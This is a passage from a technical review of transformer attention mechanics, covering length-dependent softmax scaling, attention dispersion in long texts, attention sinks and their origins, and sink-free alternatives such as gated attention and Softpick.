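If $cg$ is greater than 1, the exponent $1-cg$ is negative and the weight approaches 1 as the text grows. If $cg$ is less than 1, the weight approaches 0. The dividing line is a gap of $1/c$, and it does not move with length. For $c = 0.43$ it lies at 2.33:

| Positions | Gap of 3, ordinary softmax | Gap of 3, scaled | Gap of 2, scaled |
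|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| 4,096 | 0.005 | 0.92 | 0.24 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00002 | 0.98 | 0.13 |

In ordinary softmax, the gap itself would have to grow with the length of the text instead. To keep half the weight, the top position needs a lead of $\log(n-1)$, which grows by about 0.69 each time the text doubles in length. *Let's (not) just put things in Context* (2025) proves a similar requirement and adds that writing out intermediate reasoning does not avoid it, because a generated token can carry no more of a buried fact than the share of its attention that went to that fact.

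Chiang and Cholak used the scaling to build a transformer that can tell whether the first symbol of a string is a 1, with arbitrarily high confidence at any length. In machine translation, the scaling made no significant difference when training and test sentences had similar lengths, but it helped when they trained on sentences of up to 20 tokens and tested on longer ones.

Nakanishi (2025), in *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention*, arrived at the same rule by experiment. He let a model with 162 million parameters learn a separate multiplier for each number of positions up to 1,024, and the learned values closely followed a logarithmic curve. Scalable-Softmax therefore multiplies the scores by $s \log n$, where each head learns its own $s$, adding only 144 parameters to the whole model. In a test that hides a seven-digit number in a long text, models trained with it found the number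 fairly reliably at about ten times the training length, while the standard model failed beyond short texts. Part of that difference may come from the position encoding, which Nakanishi changed before testing without retraining the models. This change alone hurt the standard model even on short texts. Adding Scalable-Softmax to a model after training brought only part of the benefit.

Scaling has spread partly because it only requires multiplying the query, so a model can keep using the fast software written for softmax. *TabICLv2* (2026), which describes a model for tabular data, gives this as a reason to prefer scaling to replacements for softmax. In *Hybrid Linear Attention Done Right* (2026), a multiplier that grew logarithmically with position let a model find hidden facts in longer texts than a constant multiplier did.

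### The right amount of sharpening

Too large a multiplier also does harm. *Critical Attention Scaling in Long-Context Transformers*, by Chen, Lin and colleagues, analyses an idealised layer in which each position has a similarity of 1 to itself and $\rho$ to every other. The gap is $1-\rho$, so by the same reasoning as above, a multiplier of $\gamma \log n$ puts the dividing line at $\gamma = 1/(1-\rho)$. Below it, attention is nearly uniform and pulls all the vectors towards a single direction, while above it, each position attends only to itself and the layer moves no information between positions. When similarities vary between positions, there can be a middle range in which each position attends to a few others.

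Other models of the scores give different rules. *Scale-invariant Attention* (Anson, Wang and Aitchison, 2025) treats scores as draws from a normal distribution and derives a multiplier that grows like $\sqrt{\log n}$. YaRN, a popular method for extending the context of trained models, in effect uses $(\log n)^2$. *Scaling Limits of Long-Context Transformers* (Bruno, Chen and colleagues, 2026) places keys at random on a sphere in $d$ dimensions and gets $n^{2/(d-1)}$. In this model, some keys land closer to the query as the text grows, so the gaps between the best matches shrink. In 65 dimensions, the multiplier increases by only about 40% between 16 positions and a million.

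Hayase and Karakida (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention*, explain why the rules disagree. They count the positions whose score lies within a distance $t$ of the highest, including the top position itself, and call this number $N(t)$. The critical multiplier is

$$\Lambda = \max_{t>0} \frac{\log N(t)}{t}$$

They prove that with multipliers far below $\Lambda$ the weights of the top two positions become indistinguishable, and that with multipliers far above it one position gets all the weight. For equal rivals at a gap $g$, the formula gives $\log n / g$, the threshold derived above. Near rivals matter much more than distant ones. Ten thousand positions five points behind need a multiplier of about 1.8, whereas two positions only 0.1 behind need 11, and no multiplier can separate an exact tie.

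Experiments on real models support the view that no rule is universal. Hayase and Karakida ran Qwen-7B-Chat on texts beyond its training length and compared multipliers proportional to different powers of $\log n$. The model predicted the text best with powers of about 2 to 2.5. They also trained a small GPT model with a learned multiplier for each length, much as Nakanishi had done, and a power of 0.4 to 0.5 fitted the learned multipliers best. Their fit is not directly comparable with Nakanishi's, because his curve included an added constant and theirs did not. Estimates of $\Lambda$ from the scores alone gave powers above 1 for Qwen and below 1 for the GPT model, consistent with both results.

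### How many positions a head can separate

Finding one item is the simplest case, but a head may need to find several. Mudarisov and colleagues examined all 144 heads of the smallest GPT-2 model on chapters of *War and Peace*. They took the $N$ positions with the most weight, added up their weighted vectors, and measured the total distance from this sum to the weighted vectors of the other positions. They compared this distance with the value expected for $N$ positions picked at random.

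The two became statistically indistinguishable once $N$ reached about 6% of the text, or some 60 positions out of 1,024. By this measure, a head can set apart a small group of positions but treats the rest much alike. The measure is based on distances between vectors, though, and a model might still use differences that it misses. Under idealised assumptions about how the vectors are arranged, a head can distinguish at most an estimated 80% of the positions it selects.

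Sharper weights would separate more positions, but they make training harder. At a low temperature, when the two highest scores are nearly equal, a tiny change in them can move most of the weight from one position to the other.

### Long texts in practice

Similar sentences in a long text can make a fact much harder to find than the number of positions alone does. Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, tested five open models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. Each text contained a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821", and the model had to complete the same sentence at the end. With neutral filler, such as random words or numbers, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-1.5B stayed between 96% and 100% up to 32,000 tokens. When the filler consisted of similar sentences about codes, accuracy fell to between 11% and 21%.

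Most of the drop in accuracy came from sentences that gave the river a different code. In texts of up to 2,048 tokens without such a contradiction, accuracy was at least 97%, even with many sentences of the same form about other things. A contradiction makes the question ambiguous, since nothing marks 4821 as the right code, so some of the drop is not a failure of attention. The result for neutral filler is more informative. It suggests that the heads that retrieve facts have spreads well above the average, and that 32,000 poor matches do not overwhelm them.

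Liu also measured how much weight the eight most relevant heads gave to the right sentence. This weight explained 35% to 58% of the variation in the loss, while the length of the text explained only 2% to 8%. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the loss stayed near zero until the weight fell to about 0.35, then rose steeply. So a graded competition in the heads can lead to a fairly abrupt failure in the model's answer, though Liu did not intervene on the weights to test whether they caused the failure.

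Dispersion is easier to see when many of the competing items are plausible. In *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 0.6 billion parameters to identify which document in a collection answers a query. Its accuracy was 95.8% with 500 documents and 0.2% with 10,000 (about a million tokens). In the layer where the model selects its answer, the correct document's share of the attention output fell from 0.91 to 0.01.

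The scores also got worse with more documents. With 500 documents, at least one head in that layer ranked the right document first for 98% of queries. That share fell to 33% with 5,000 documents and 8% with 10,000. Multiplying the scores by $\log n$ raised accuracy at 10,000 documents to about 17%, and restricting later layers to the 256 best-scoring documents raised it to 18.8%.

These figures are low partly because the task had become much harder. A conventional search model, which compares the query with each document separately and so doesn't divide weight among them, fell from 95.5% to 20.2% on the same collections. Dispersion can therefore account for the drop from roughly 20% to 0.2%, but most of the earlier decline would have happened without it. The same comparison weakens their result for Gemini-3-flash, an earlier commercial model from Google, which fell from 95.0% to 16.2%, not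 much worse than the search model.

Keeping the weights concentrated is not enough either. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures*, trained models with 345 million parameters on texts of 8,000 tokens and measured how much the entropy of their attention changed on longer ones. At 64,000 tokens it had changed by 2.64 with ordinary attention and by 1.31 with logarithmic scaling added. In two designs that let each query attend to a fixed number of text blocks, it changed by only 0.31 and 0.20. But one of these designs found a single hidden fact in only 25% of texts at 32,000 tokens, while the other found it in 99% at 512,000. The more accurate one did better because it ranked the right block first more often.

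*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) uses "dilution" for a different effect, which appears when a model stores keys and values as 8-bit numbers to save memory. In texts of about 10,000 to 64,000 tokens, rounding left 60 to 120 keys sharing each distinct score. Lowering the temperature cannot separate these keys because their scores are exactly equal.

### Losers that prevail by number

A dispersed head gives no single item most of its weight, but its output can still be strong. In the model that Gollapudi and colleagues studied, the attention output shrank by only 36% as the number of documents grew from 500 to 10,000, while the right document's contribution to it fell almost to zero. Later layers therefore still received a strong signal, but it came almost entirely from the wrong documents.

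In a softmax head, the winning item's weight depends on the number of rivals as well as their strength, unless the model sharpens its scores to compensate. In global workspace theory, by contrast, contents that fail to enter the workspace are not broadcast as an average, and adding more of them does not weaken the winner's broadcast.

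## Attention sinks: where the weight goes when a head has nothing to fetch

The language model Gemma 7B has an attention head that responds to apostrophes. Everywhere else in a text, the head puts its weight on the first position, which holds only a marker for the start of the text. The head's weights must add up to one even where it has nothing to respond to, so the first position takes the unneeded weight. Federico Barbero and colleagues described this head in 2025, and *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) treats it as an example of a common pattern.

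An attention sink is a position that draws a large share of the weight from many queries, whatever the text is about. If the sink's value is close to zero, a head that attends to it adds almost nothing to the residual stream, so the operation is a no-op. Some heads do this throughout a text. Tianyu Guo and colleagues found one in Llama 2-7B that attends to many different positions in computer code but almost only to the first position in Wikipedia articles. They call such a head active-dormant because it is active on one kind of input and dormant on another.

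### How common sinks are

Kevin Clark and colleagues noticed the pattern in 2019 in BERT, an early language model that reads a text in both directions. Many of its heads attended mainly to the markers that separate sentences, and they suggested that this was a no-op, a way for a head to do almost nothing. Guangxuan Xiao and colleagues named the pattern "attention sinks" in 2023, when they wanted to run language models on endless streams of text. To save memory, they discarded the oldest keys and values. This worked until the first few tokens dropped out, when the model's predictions suddenly became far worse (Rizwan, Salam and Uddin, 2026, *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*). Keeping four initial tokens solved the problem. The softmax formula suggests why. If a sink holds 80% of a head's weight and then disappears from the sum, every other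 weight becomes five times as large, and a head that was doing almost nothing starts adding a strong mixture of irrelevant values.

In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) counted how many heads have a sink at the first position. A head qualified if it gave that position more than 30% of its weight on average, in texts of 64 tokens.

| Model | Ordinary text | Random tokens | One token repeated |
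|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 77% | 70% | 62% |
| Mistral-7B | 97% | 75% | 0% |
| LLaMA2-7B | 92% | 90% | 0% |
| LLaMA3-8B | 99% | 91% | 0% |

Random tokens also produce attention sinks, so sinks depend little on the meaning of the text. When every token is the same, the Llama and Mistral models compute identical vectors at all positions, so every position looks like the first and the attention weight spreads across all of them. GPT-2 adds a different learned vector at each position, so its positions remain distinct even when the tokens are the same.

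Sinks also occur in a model with only 14 million parameters. Rizwan and colleagues report that in a model with 15 billion, the first token received 46.7% of all attention weight, and 83% in one layer. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, also lists sinks in image models, where they often fall on patches of plain background. The survey counts a token as a sink only if it also carries little information. But some positions that attract weight from everywhere do carry content, and the weights alone cannot distinguish these from sinks.

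### How the first position becomes a sink

A sink token needs a key that matches most queries and, if attending to it is to add almost nothing to the head's output, a value near zero. In LLaMA3-8B, Gu and colleagues found that the first token's key and value are much shorter vectors than those of other tokens. A score is the length of the query times the length of the key times the cosine of the angle between them. The first token's short key reduces its scores, but the key points so nearly in the same direction as the queries that it still usually gets the highest score.

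In the residual stream at the first position, a few entries are enormous, sometimes thousands of times larger than the rest. Researchers call these massive activations. Before each attention layer, the model rescales every vector to a standard size. The few giant entries then make up nearly the whole vector, and the differences between one first token and another shrink to almost nothing. Every head therefore receives almost the same input from this position in every text, so it can learn to always produce a key that draws attention and a value near zero there.

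Súkeník, Lampert and colleagues (2026), in *Sink vs. diagonal patterns as mechanisms for attention switch and oversmoothing prevention*, worked out when the arrangement of the vectors allows this. It is enough that the first position's vector has a cosine of zero or less with each of the others. A head can then learn a matrix that gives the first position the highest score for any chosen set of queries. The condition held for every token they checked in the middle layers of GPT-2 small, Llama 3.1-8B and Gemma 7B.

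The model still has to recognise which position is the first. Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, traced how it does so within two blocks, each consisting of an attention layer and a layer that works on positions separately. Because later positions are masked, the first position can attend only to itself, while every other position receives an average over several values. Averaging vectors that point in different directions makes the result shorter. Suppose that all values have length 1 and a cosine of $\alpha$ with some common direction, and are otherwise random. The expected squared length of a head's output is then

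$$\alpha^2 + (1-\alpha^2)\sum_i w_i^2$$

At the first position one weight equals 1, so the sum of the squared weights is 1 and the output keeps its full length. With $n$ equal weights, that sum is only $1/n$. In the first layer of Llama 3.1-8B, the measured output length falls from 0.87 at the first position to 0.63 sixteen tokens later and 0.59 after 64 tokens. Later layers amplify this small difference into a very long vector that points in nearly the same direction for every text.

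An experiment by Li and colleagues, which Peng and colleagues cite, supports this account. Preventing a token in the middle of a text from attending to earlier positions turned it into a sink, but simply making its vector longer did not.

The start marker may not matter much. When Peng and colleagues removed it from Llama 3.1-8B, the share of heads with a sink at the first position fell from 94% to 89%, and from the third layer onwards it hardly changed. But in Mistral-7B, the share fell from 87% to 2%. Mistral was trained with attention restricted to a window of recent tokens, so the start marker was usually outside it, and the model seems never to have learned to recognise the first position without the marker. Mistral even predicted the text slightly better when the marker was removed. This suggests that some models don't need a sink at the first position, though the measure doesn't show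 whether the weight moved to another token.

Massive activations are not essential for sinks either. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) reports that changing how gradients flow through the values during training largely removed the massive activations, but the sinks remained.

### A way to do nothing

If sinks exist because the weights must sum to one, removing that requirement should remove the sinks. Gu and colleagues tested this by training models of about 60 million parameters with a sigmoid in place of the exponential. A sigmoid gives each position a weight between 0 and 1, regardless of the others. When the researchers still divided the weights by their total, 30% of heads formed sinks, compared with 18% under ordinary softmax. Without the division, 0.4% did, and the model predicted text equally well. At one billion parameters, dropping the division and the exponential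 reduced the share of heads with sinks from 45% to 2.5%, but made predictions slightly worse.

In another experiment, researchers gave each head an extra slot with a learned key and a fixed value. When the value was zero, 73% of heads used the slot as a sink, and none used the first token. When they set the value to a vector of length 1, 5 and 20, the share of heads using the slot fell to 70%, 44% and 1.5%, respectively. At length 20, 26% of heads used the first token as a sink again. Heads therefore seem to put their unused weight where it least affects the output.

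Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, give a simple bound that leads to the same conclusion. Suppose that a sink gets at least $1-\epsilon$ of the weight, that the longest value has length $V$, and that the head's output is no longer than $\delta$. The other positions can contribute at most $\epsilon V$, so they can cancel very little of the sink's own contribution. Its value can therefore be no longer than

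$$\frac{\delta + \epsilon V}{1-\epsilon}$$

For example, if the sink has 95% of the weight, the longest value vector has length 1, and the output has length at most 0.05, then the sink's value vector has length at most about 0.11.

They also intervened on trained image models. For sinks with small values, setting the value to zero barely changed the model's final representations. Giving the sink an ordinary value or removing the attention to it disrupted those representations. This is good evidence that the model depends on these positions to keep its heads' outputs small.

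The training task also affects how much weight the first token receives. Rizwan and colleagues trained very small models, with about a million parameters, to find a value in a random sequence. When a model also had to predict every token along the way, the first token received 32% of the weight on average. When only the final answer counted, it received 5%, and accuracy was about the same. This fits the no-op explanation, since in the second case most positions could receive useless information without penalty. But the exact figures mean little, because the models were barely better at the task than one that names any value it has seen, and three training runs with every token predicted produced sinks of 46%, 9% and 41%.

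### Protection against over-mixing

Another explanation is that sinks limit how much the network mixes information across positions. As successive layers average values, the vectors at different positions may become so similar that the model can no longer tell them apart, which researchers call over-mixing or over-smoothing. Weight on a sink with a near-zero value adds almost nothing to the mix. If this explanation is right, sinks should be stronger in larger models and in models trained on longer texts, and Barbero and colleagues found both.

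Evenly spread attention seems to do this damage in real transformers, although two things could counteract it. The residual stream preserves each position's own vector, and a head's value matrix could push the vectors apart again. Súkeník and colleagues proved that such matrices are possible, then checked whether they occur in four trained models. In most heads, the vectors still became more alike as attention became more even.

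A head could also avoid mixing by having each token attend to its own position, and Súkeník and colleagues found that this pattern, called diagonal attention, is common. Over-mixing therefore explains why heads avoid averaging over everything, but not why so many attend to the first position. They argue that a sink usually requires smaller numbers in the query and key matrices than diagonal attention does, and training normally penalises large ones. Gu and colleagues' results partly fit this explanation. Increasing the penalty fivefold raised the share of heads with sinks from 18% to 41%, but 15% of heads formed sinks even without any penalty.

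Over-mixing is also a problem for graph transformers, which process networks such as the atoms of a molecule. *Why don't Graph Transformers attend to the same token?* (2026) reports that one such model, GRIT, rarely forms sinks, and forms even fewer when trained on larger graphs. Replacing its scoring method with the dot product that ordinary transformers use made it form sinks far more often. The pressure against mixing therefore produces sinks only if the model has a suitable way of scoring positions.

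The two explanations are compatible, since a head that does nothing also avoids mixing information between tokens. The no-op account has stronger experimental support because it predicts what happens when the weights no longer have to sum to one and when the sink's value changes. Over-mixing may explain why a deep model needs so many idle heads.

### A product of training

Neither account fully explains why the weight gathers on one position, because a head that needs to contribute a fixed vector could get it from an even average over several tokens. In *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions*, Varre, Rofin and Flammarion (2026) argue that training favours concentration even when the task does not.

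They study a single set of weights and values that training adjusts together. Let $u_i$ measure how much the value of position $i$ helps with the task. During training, its score changes at a rate proportional to

$$w_i\Big(u_i - \sum_j w_j u_j\Big)$$

A position's score rises if it helps more than the weighted average and falls if it helps less. Positions with more weight also receive larger improvements to their values, which increases their advantage. Biologists use equations of this form to describe how fitter variants spread through a population. Varre and colleagues prove that for a standard classification loss, a small initial lead grows until one position holds all the weight. When the task is to match a fixed target vector, the error can shrink too quickly for this to happen, leaving the weights only partly concentrated.

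They also compared two language models with seven billion parameters and matched training, one with softmax and one with sigmoid weights that need not sum to one. The softmax model concentrated its weights much more. But the proof assumes that the gradient always points along the same target direction, which real training does not guarantee. In their theoretical model, the winning position also ends up supplying the whole output, whereas a no-op sink supplies almost nothing, so the theory explains the concentration of weight better than it explains the sink's empty values.

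Gu and colleagues found that training affects whether attention sinks form and where. Sinks appeared after between 1,000 and 2,000 training steps, were weaker with small learning rates and did not form when there was too little training data. Replacing the first two tokens of every training text with random ones moved most sinks to the second position. These results are compatible with sinks having a useful function, because a model has to learn where to put unused attention weight.

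### Ran-Milo's trigger task

Ran-Milo shows that, for one simple task, a softmax model cannot do without a sink, whatever solution training finds. Each sequence begins with a start marker, followed by ordinary tokens with random content and a single trigger token at a random position. At the trigger, the model must output the average of all the tokens after the start marker, including the trigger itself. At every other position it must output zero. If the trigger is in fourth place, for example, the model must output the average of the second, third and fourth tokens there. The apostrophe head behaves similarly, acting on a trigger and remaining inactive otherwise.

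The theorem concerns a single softmax attention layer. For any small $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ and any sequence length of at least four, any model with low enough worst-case error gives the start marker at least $1-\epsilon$ of the weight at every non-trigger position, in at least a fraction $1-\delta$ of sequences.

The proof relies on the fact that a token has the same value whichever query reads it. An ordinary position needs the values it reads to be empty, but the trigger needs them to be informative. In outline:

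1. Suppose that a model solves the task almost perfectly without a sink. Then, in a substantial share of sequences, some ordinary position gives a noticeable weight to an ordinary token.
2. The output at that position must be close to zero. By looking at short sequences, where few other values could cancel a contribution, Ran-Milo shows that the token's value must itself be close to zero.
3. Since contents are random and continuous, this applies to a whole range of tokens. Among them are two tokens that clearly differ in one entry and agree in all the others.
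4. Place each of the two between a start marker and a trigger. The correct outputs at the trigger differ by half the difference between the two tokens. The model's outputs contain almost nothing of either token, and can differ only by some multiple of the trigger's own value. One can choose the differing entry so that no such multiple makes up the difference.

The model must therefore make a large error on at least one of the two sequences, which contradicts the assumption. A sink removes this conflict because ordinary positions put their weight on the start marker and all the other values remain informative.

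For models with several layers, Ran-Milo proves the weaker result that in nearly every sequence with an ordinary token before the trigger, some layer has a sink for at least one ordinary position. The single-layer proof also covers functions other than softmax, provided the weights always sum to at least some fixed positive amount and adding a position never increases another position's weight.

Attention based on the ReLU function, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, needs no sink. In Ran-Milo's construction, the trigger's query scores 1 with every token except the start marker, and every other query scores 0 with all tokens. The layer applies ReLU to these scores and divides by the number of tokens after the start marker. The output is the exact average at the trigger and zero everywhere else, where all the weights are zero. As the theory predicts,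 when models were trained on sequences of 16 tokens, the softmax models put nearly all their weight on the start marker at ordinary positions, while the ReLU models put almost none there.

### What the theorem does not cover

The result applies to tasks that require no output at some positions and detailed information at others. Nobody has proved that predicting ordinary text is such a task for any particular head, although the apostrophe head suggests that it sometimes is. The multi-layer theorem does not specify which layer must have the sink. In a trained model with four layers of four heads, Ran-Milo found a head that gave the start marker almost no weight, while other heads formed strong sinks. The theorems also cover only stacks of attention layers, without the residual stream or the layers that process each position separately.

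The task requires an output of exactly zero, which may be stricter than a language model needs. Súkeník and colleagues point out that a head can stop information from moving between positions and still add something computed from the current token alone, as diagonal attention does without a sink. They also criticise Ran-Milo's assumption that any pair of tokens that can appear late in a sequence can also appear in second and third place. Their own theorem doesn't need this assumption, and it takes position encodings into account. They prove that, under mild conditions which they checked in trained models, a head outputs zero for some of its tokens if and only if those tokens attend to a sink.

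Ran-Milo notes that trying to remove sinks by training a softmax model to spread its attention weight could therefore backfire, because a head that needs to be inactive might create another sink elsewhere. Several newer designs instead allow a head to output nothing.

### A winner that sends nothing

A sink can receive most of a head's weight because no content matches the query well. For another position to receive more weight than the sink, its score must be higher than the sink's. In the table below, the sink has a score of 6 and 98 irrelevant positions each have a score of 0, while the score of one further position varies.

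| Score of the further position | Its weight | Weight of the sink | Its weight if there were no sink |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.002 | 0.80 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 0.77 | 0.17 |
| 6 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 1.00 |

A moderately good match gets 17% of the weight without the sink but only 4% with it. If $s_0$ is the sink's score, the weight of any other position is

$$w_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{e^{s_0} + \sum_{j \geq 1} e^{s_j}}$$

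This is the normalisation formula for the visual cortex with $e^{s_0}$ in place of $\sigma$, so a trained model can use an ordinary position to supply the constant that softmax lacks. Since the sink's value vector is nearly zero, the weights that affect the output add up to less than one, and their sum shrinks when every match is poor. Unlike $\sigma$ in the cortical model, the sink's score depends on the query, so a head can require a stronger match at one position than at the next.

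Dispersion affects sinks too. With 10,000 irrelevant positions instead of 98, a sink with a score of 6 would hold only 4% of the weight, and the head would return an average of irrelevant values. In Rizwan and colleagues' small models, the first token's share fell from 32% in sequences of 96 tokens to 13% in sequences of 768. A head therefore needs a sink whose score lead grows with the number of positions if it is to keep its output small in long texts.

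An attention sink lets a head contribute almost nothing for a given query, somewhat like the brain's response to an image too faint to enter the workspace. However, the sink affects only that head for that query, not the whole system.

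## Attention heads that are allowed to select nothing

A head wouldn't need a sink to absorb its unused weight if its weights on the text could sum to less than one. Researchers have tried adding a term to the softmax denominator, multiplying the head's output by a number between 0 and 1, and replacing softmax altogether. According to the survey by Su and colleagues, early work mostly used sinks, and systematic attempts to remove them began in about 2025. One motive for removing them is that the massive activations that accompany sinks make it harder to store a model's numbers at low precision.

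### Adding 1 to the denominator

The simplest proposal comes from a blog post. Miller (2023), in *Attention Is Off By One*, suggested this formula so that a head with no good match can add almost nothing:

$$w_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{1 + \sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

Suppose three positions all have a score of −4. Softmax gives each a weight of one third, just as it would if they all had a score of 4. With 1 added to the denominator, each gets 0.018/1.055, or about 0.017, and the three weights sum to only 0.05. If all three scores are 4, each weight is 0.331 and the sum is 0.99, so the total now depends on how good the matches are.

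The ratio between any two weights is the same as in softmax, so the positions still compete with each other. They also compete with the 1 in the denominator, which has the same effect as an extra position with a fixed score of 0 and a value of zero. The constant $\sigma$ has the same role in models of the visual cortex.

Like an ordinary sink, this fixed rival becomes weaker as the text gets longer. If 1,000 positions each have a score of −4, their exponentials sum to 18.3, and they get 95% of the weight. To reduce that to 5%, the head would have to give each of them a score of about −9.9.

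### What the drop from 65% to 3.3% measures

Miller ran no experiments but was almost certain that the change would get rid of massive activations. Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024) tested the formula in *From Attention to Activation*. They compared two models with 1.4 billion parameters, measuring how often, over all queries and heads, the first token received more weight than any other token. This happened in 65% of cases in the first model and 3.3% in the second. The second model used both Miller's formula and a new training algorithm called OrthoAdam, while the first used neither.

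They tested the two changes separately in models with 130 million parameters. With Miller's formula alone, the first token's share of the total weight fell from 46% to 4%, and it ranked first in 2% of cases instead of 53%. With OrthoAdam alone, it still ranked first in 42% of cases. At this size, the formula accounts for nearly all of the effect. It did not harm the model's predictions. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error for which lower is better, was 22.7 with the formula and 22.9 without it.

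Miller's prediction about massive activations was only partly right. The largest activations at the first token fell from about 7,000 to 1,100, but those at other positions hardly changed. The largest activations fell much further when Kaul and colleagues also used OrthoAdam.

### A learned term for each head

In the models that OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes, each head learns its own constant $b$:

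$$w_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{e^{b} + \sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

Miller's formula is the case where $b$ is 0. With a larger $b$, only stronger matches get much weight. Half of the models' layers attend only to the most recent 128 tokens. In a long text, those layers cannot use the first token as a sink because it is out of reach, but the learned term $b$ is always available. $b$ is the same for every query, unlike the score of an ordinary sink. The model card does not report how the models would perform without $b$.

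### A gate on the head's output

Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, left the softmax as it was and multiplied the head's output by a gate. If $y$ is the output and $x$ is the vector at the query's position, the new output is

$$y' = y \odot \sigma(xW), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, not the cortical constant, $W$ is a learned matrix, and $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry. The positions compete as before, and their weights still sum to one. But a gate of 0.1 makes weights of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04 act like 0.084, 0.011 and 0.004.

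The researchers compared many variants in a model with 15 billion parameters, of which it uses about 2.5 billion for each token.

| Variant | Perplexity | Weight on the first token |
|---|---|---|
| No gate | 6.026 | 46.7% |
| A gate for each entry of a head's output | 5.761 | 4.8% |
| One gate for each head | 5.792 | 7.3% |
| A gate on the values | 5.820 | 29.7% |
| A gate that ignores the input | 5.917 | 36.4% |
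| A gate limited to between 0.5 and 1 | 5.900 | 45.1% |

Removing the sink required a gate that depended on the query and could nearly close. A gate on the values did much less to remove it. This fits Ran-Milo's proof, because every query reads the same gated value.

Heads' ability to output nothing explains only part of the improvement in predictions. A gate that never falls below 0.5 still produced nearly half of the improvement in perplexity. Rescaling each head's output to a standard size produced about two thirds of it, even though rescaling makes small outputs larger. Qiu and colleagues attribute much of the gain to nonlinearity. Without a gate, a head multiplies each value by two matrices in succession, which is equivalent to multiplying by one matrix. A nonlinear step between the two allows more complex functions.

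The gate also made training more stable. In a model with 1.7 billion parameters and 48 layers, doubling the learning rate raised perplexity from 7.42 to 9.20 without the gate, but only from 7.29 to 7.33 with it. In a longer run at the higher rate, training failed without the gate. The researchers suggest that smaller activations lead to fewer rounding errors.

The researchers tested the models on long texts with RULER, a set of retrieval and reasoning tests. At 32,000 tokens, the longest texts in training, the models scored almost the same, 79.8 with the gate and 79.5 without, so the sink did little harm at that length. When the researchers extended the models' position encoding to cover 128,000 tokens, the gated model scored 58.8 at the new length and the ungated model scored 31.7. They think that sinks adapt poorly to the changed encoding, but they have not tested this explanation.

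### Softpick

Softpick, which Zuhri, Fuadi and Aji (2025), in *Softpick*, proposed as a replacement for softmax, can give every position a weight of exactly zero:

$$w_i = \frac{\max(e^{s_i}-1,\ 0)}{\sum_j |e^{s_j}-1|}$$

A position with a negative score gets no weight, so three scores of −4 give three zeros. These positions still count in the denominator so that they receive a gradient in training. Without that gradient, a head whose output had fallen to zero might never recover.

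This causes a problem in long texts. Suppose that one position has a score of 3 and 1,000 others have a score of −4. Softmax gives the first a weight of 0.52, but Softpick gives it only 0.02. Softpick gives the other positions zero weight, but each still adds 0.98 to the denominator, compared with 0.018 in softmax.

Softpick completely removed attention sinks in models with 340 million and 1.8 billion parameters. Some heads that relied on a sink under softmax gave every token zero weight in one text and gave weight to only a few specific tokens in another. The smaller model performed about as well as its softmax counterpart, but the larger one scored between 2.5 and 6 percentage points lower on four tests. Softpick did not help either model find a number hidden in a long text, and Zuhri and colleagues suspect that shrinking attention weights are the reason.

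Another possible cause is that heads may select nothing too often. At the end of training, 9% of heads in the smaller model and 21% in the larger one produced almost no output for at least 95% of tokens. Switching these heads off completely hardly affected the larger model, which means much of its capacity was wasted. The share of such heads was still falling when training stopped, so longer training might have helped.

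### How the designs compare

Zuhri and colleagues also trained 340-million-parameter models with each design for 10,000 steps. The runs were too short to compare model quality, but long enough for sinks to form. The table uses Gu and colleagues' 30% criterion for a sink.

| Design | Heads with a sink | Largest activation | Weights of exactly zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 34.9% | 271 | 0.2% |
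| Softmax with 1 added | 16.4% | 84 | 0.1% |
| Learned term, as in gpt-oss | 8.8% | 107 | 0.1% |
| Gate on the output | 2.0% | 49 | 0.7% |
| Softpick | 0.0% | 59 | 92.7% |

The few zeros in the first four rows come from rounding. The researchers also tried a version of Softpick without the negative scores in the denominator, so that the remaining weights sum to one. It produced many exact zeros, but 25.6% of heads still had sinks. Giving the losers zero weight is therefore not enough to remove sinks if the winners' weights must still sum to one.

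The learned term and the gate have more in common than their formulas suggest. Fu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers*, show that a head with a term $b$ in its denominator returns the ordinary softmax average multiplied by

$$g = \sigma(L - b), \qquad L = \log \sum_j e^{s_j}$$

For three scores of −4 and a $b$ of 0, $L$ is −2.9 and $g$ is 0.05, the total found earlier. An ordinary sink with an empty value works the same way, with its own score in place of $b$. Qiu and colleagues' gate differs in that it depends only on the vector at the query's position, whereas $L$ measures how well the query matches the keys. Their gate can therefore close even when there is an excellent match and open when there is none.

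In models with 0.6, 1 and 2 billion parameters, the learned term and the gate both beat ordinary softmax, by 0.1 to 0.9 percentage points on an average of ten tests. Neither was consistently better, and gaps this small could partly reflect chance differences between runs. In all three designs, some heads contributed little on almost all texts. When Fu and colleagues added a penalty for using heads unequally, average scores rose by 0.2 to 1.4 points, so models may leave more heads idle than is useful.

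Companies have adopted both designs. Among models released in 2025 and 2026, gpt-oss and DeepSeek-V4 use the learned term, while Alibaba's Qwen3-Next, Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.6 use the gate. Qwen3, from 2025, still used ordinary softmax. Adding an alternative does not guarantee that a model will stop using the first token as a sink, since that token can still receive substantial attention in DeepSeek-V4.

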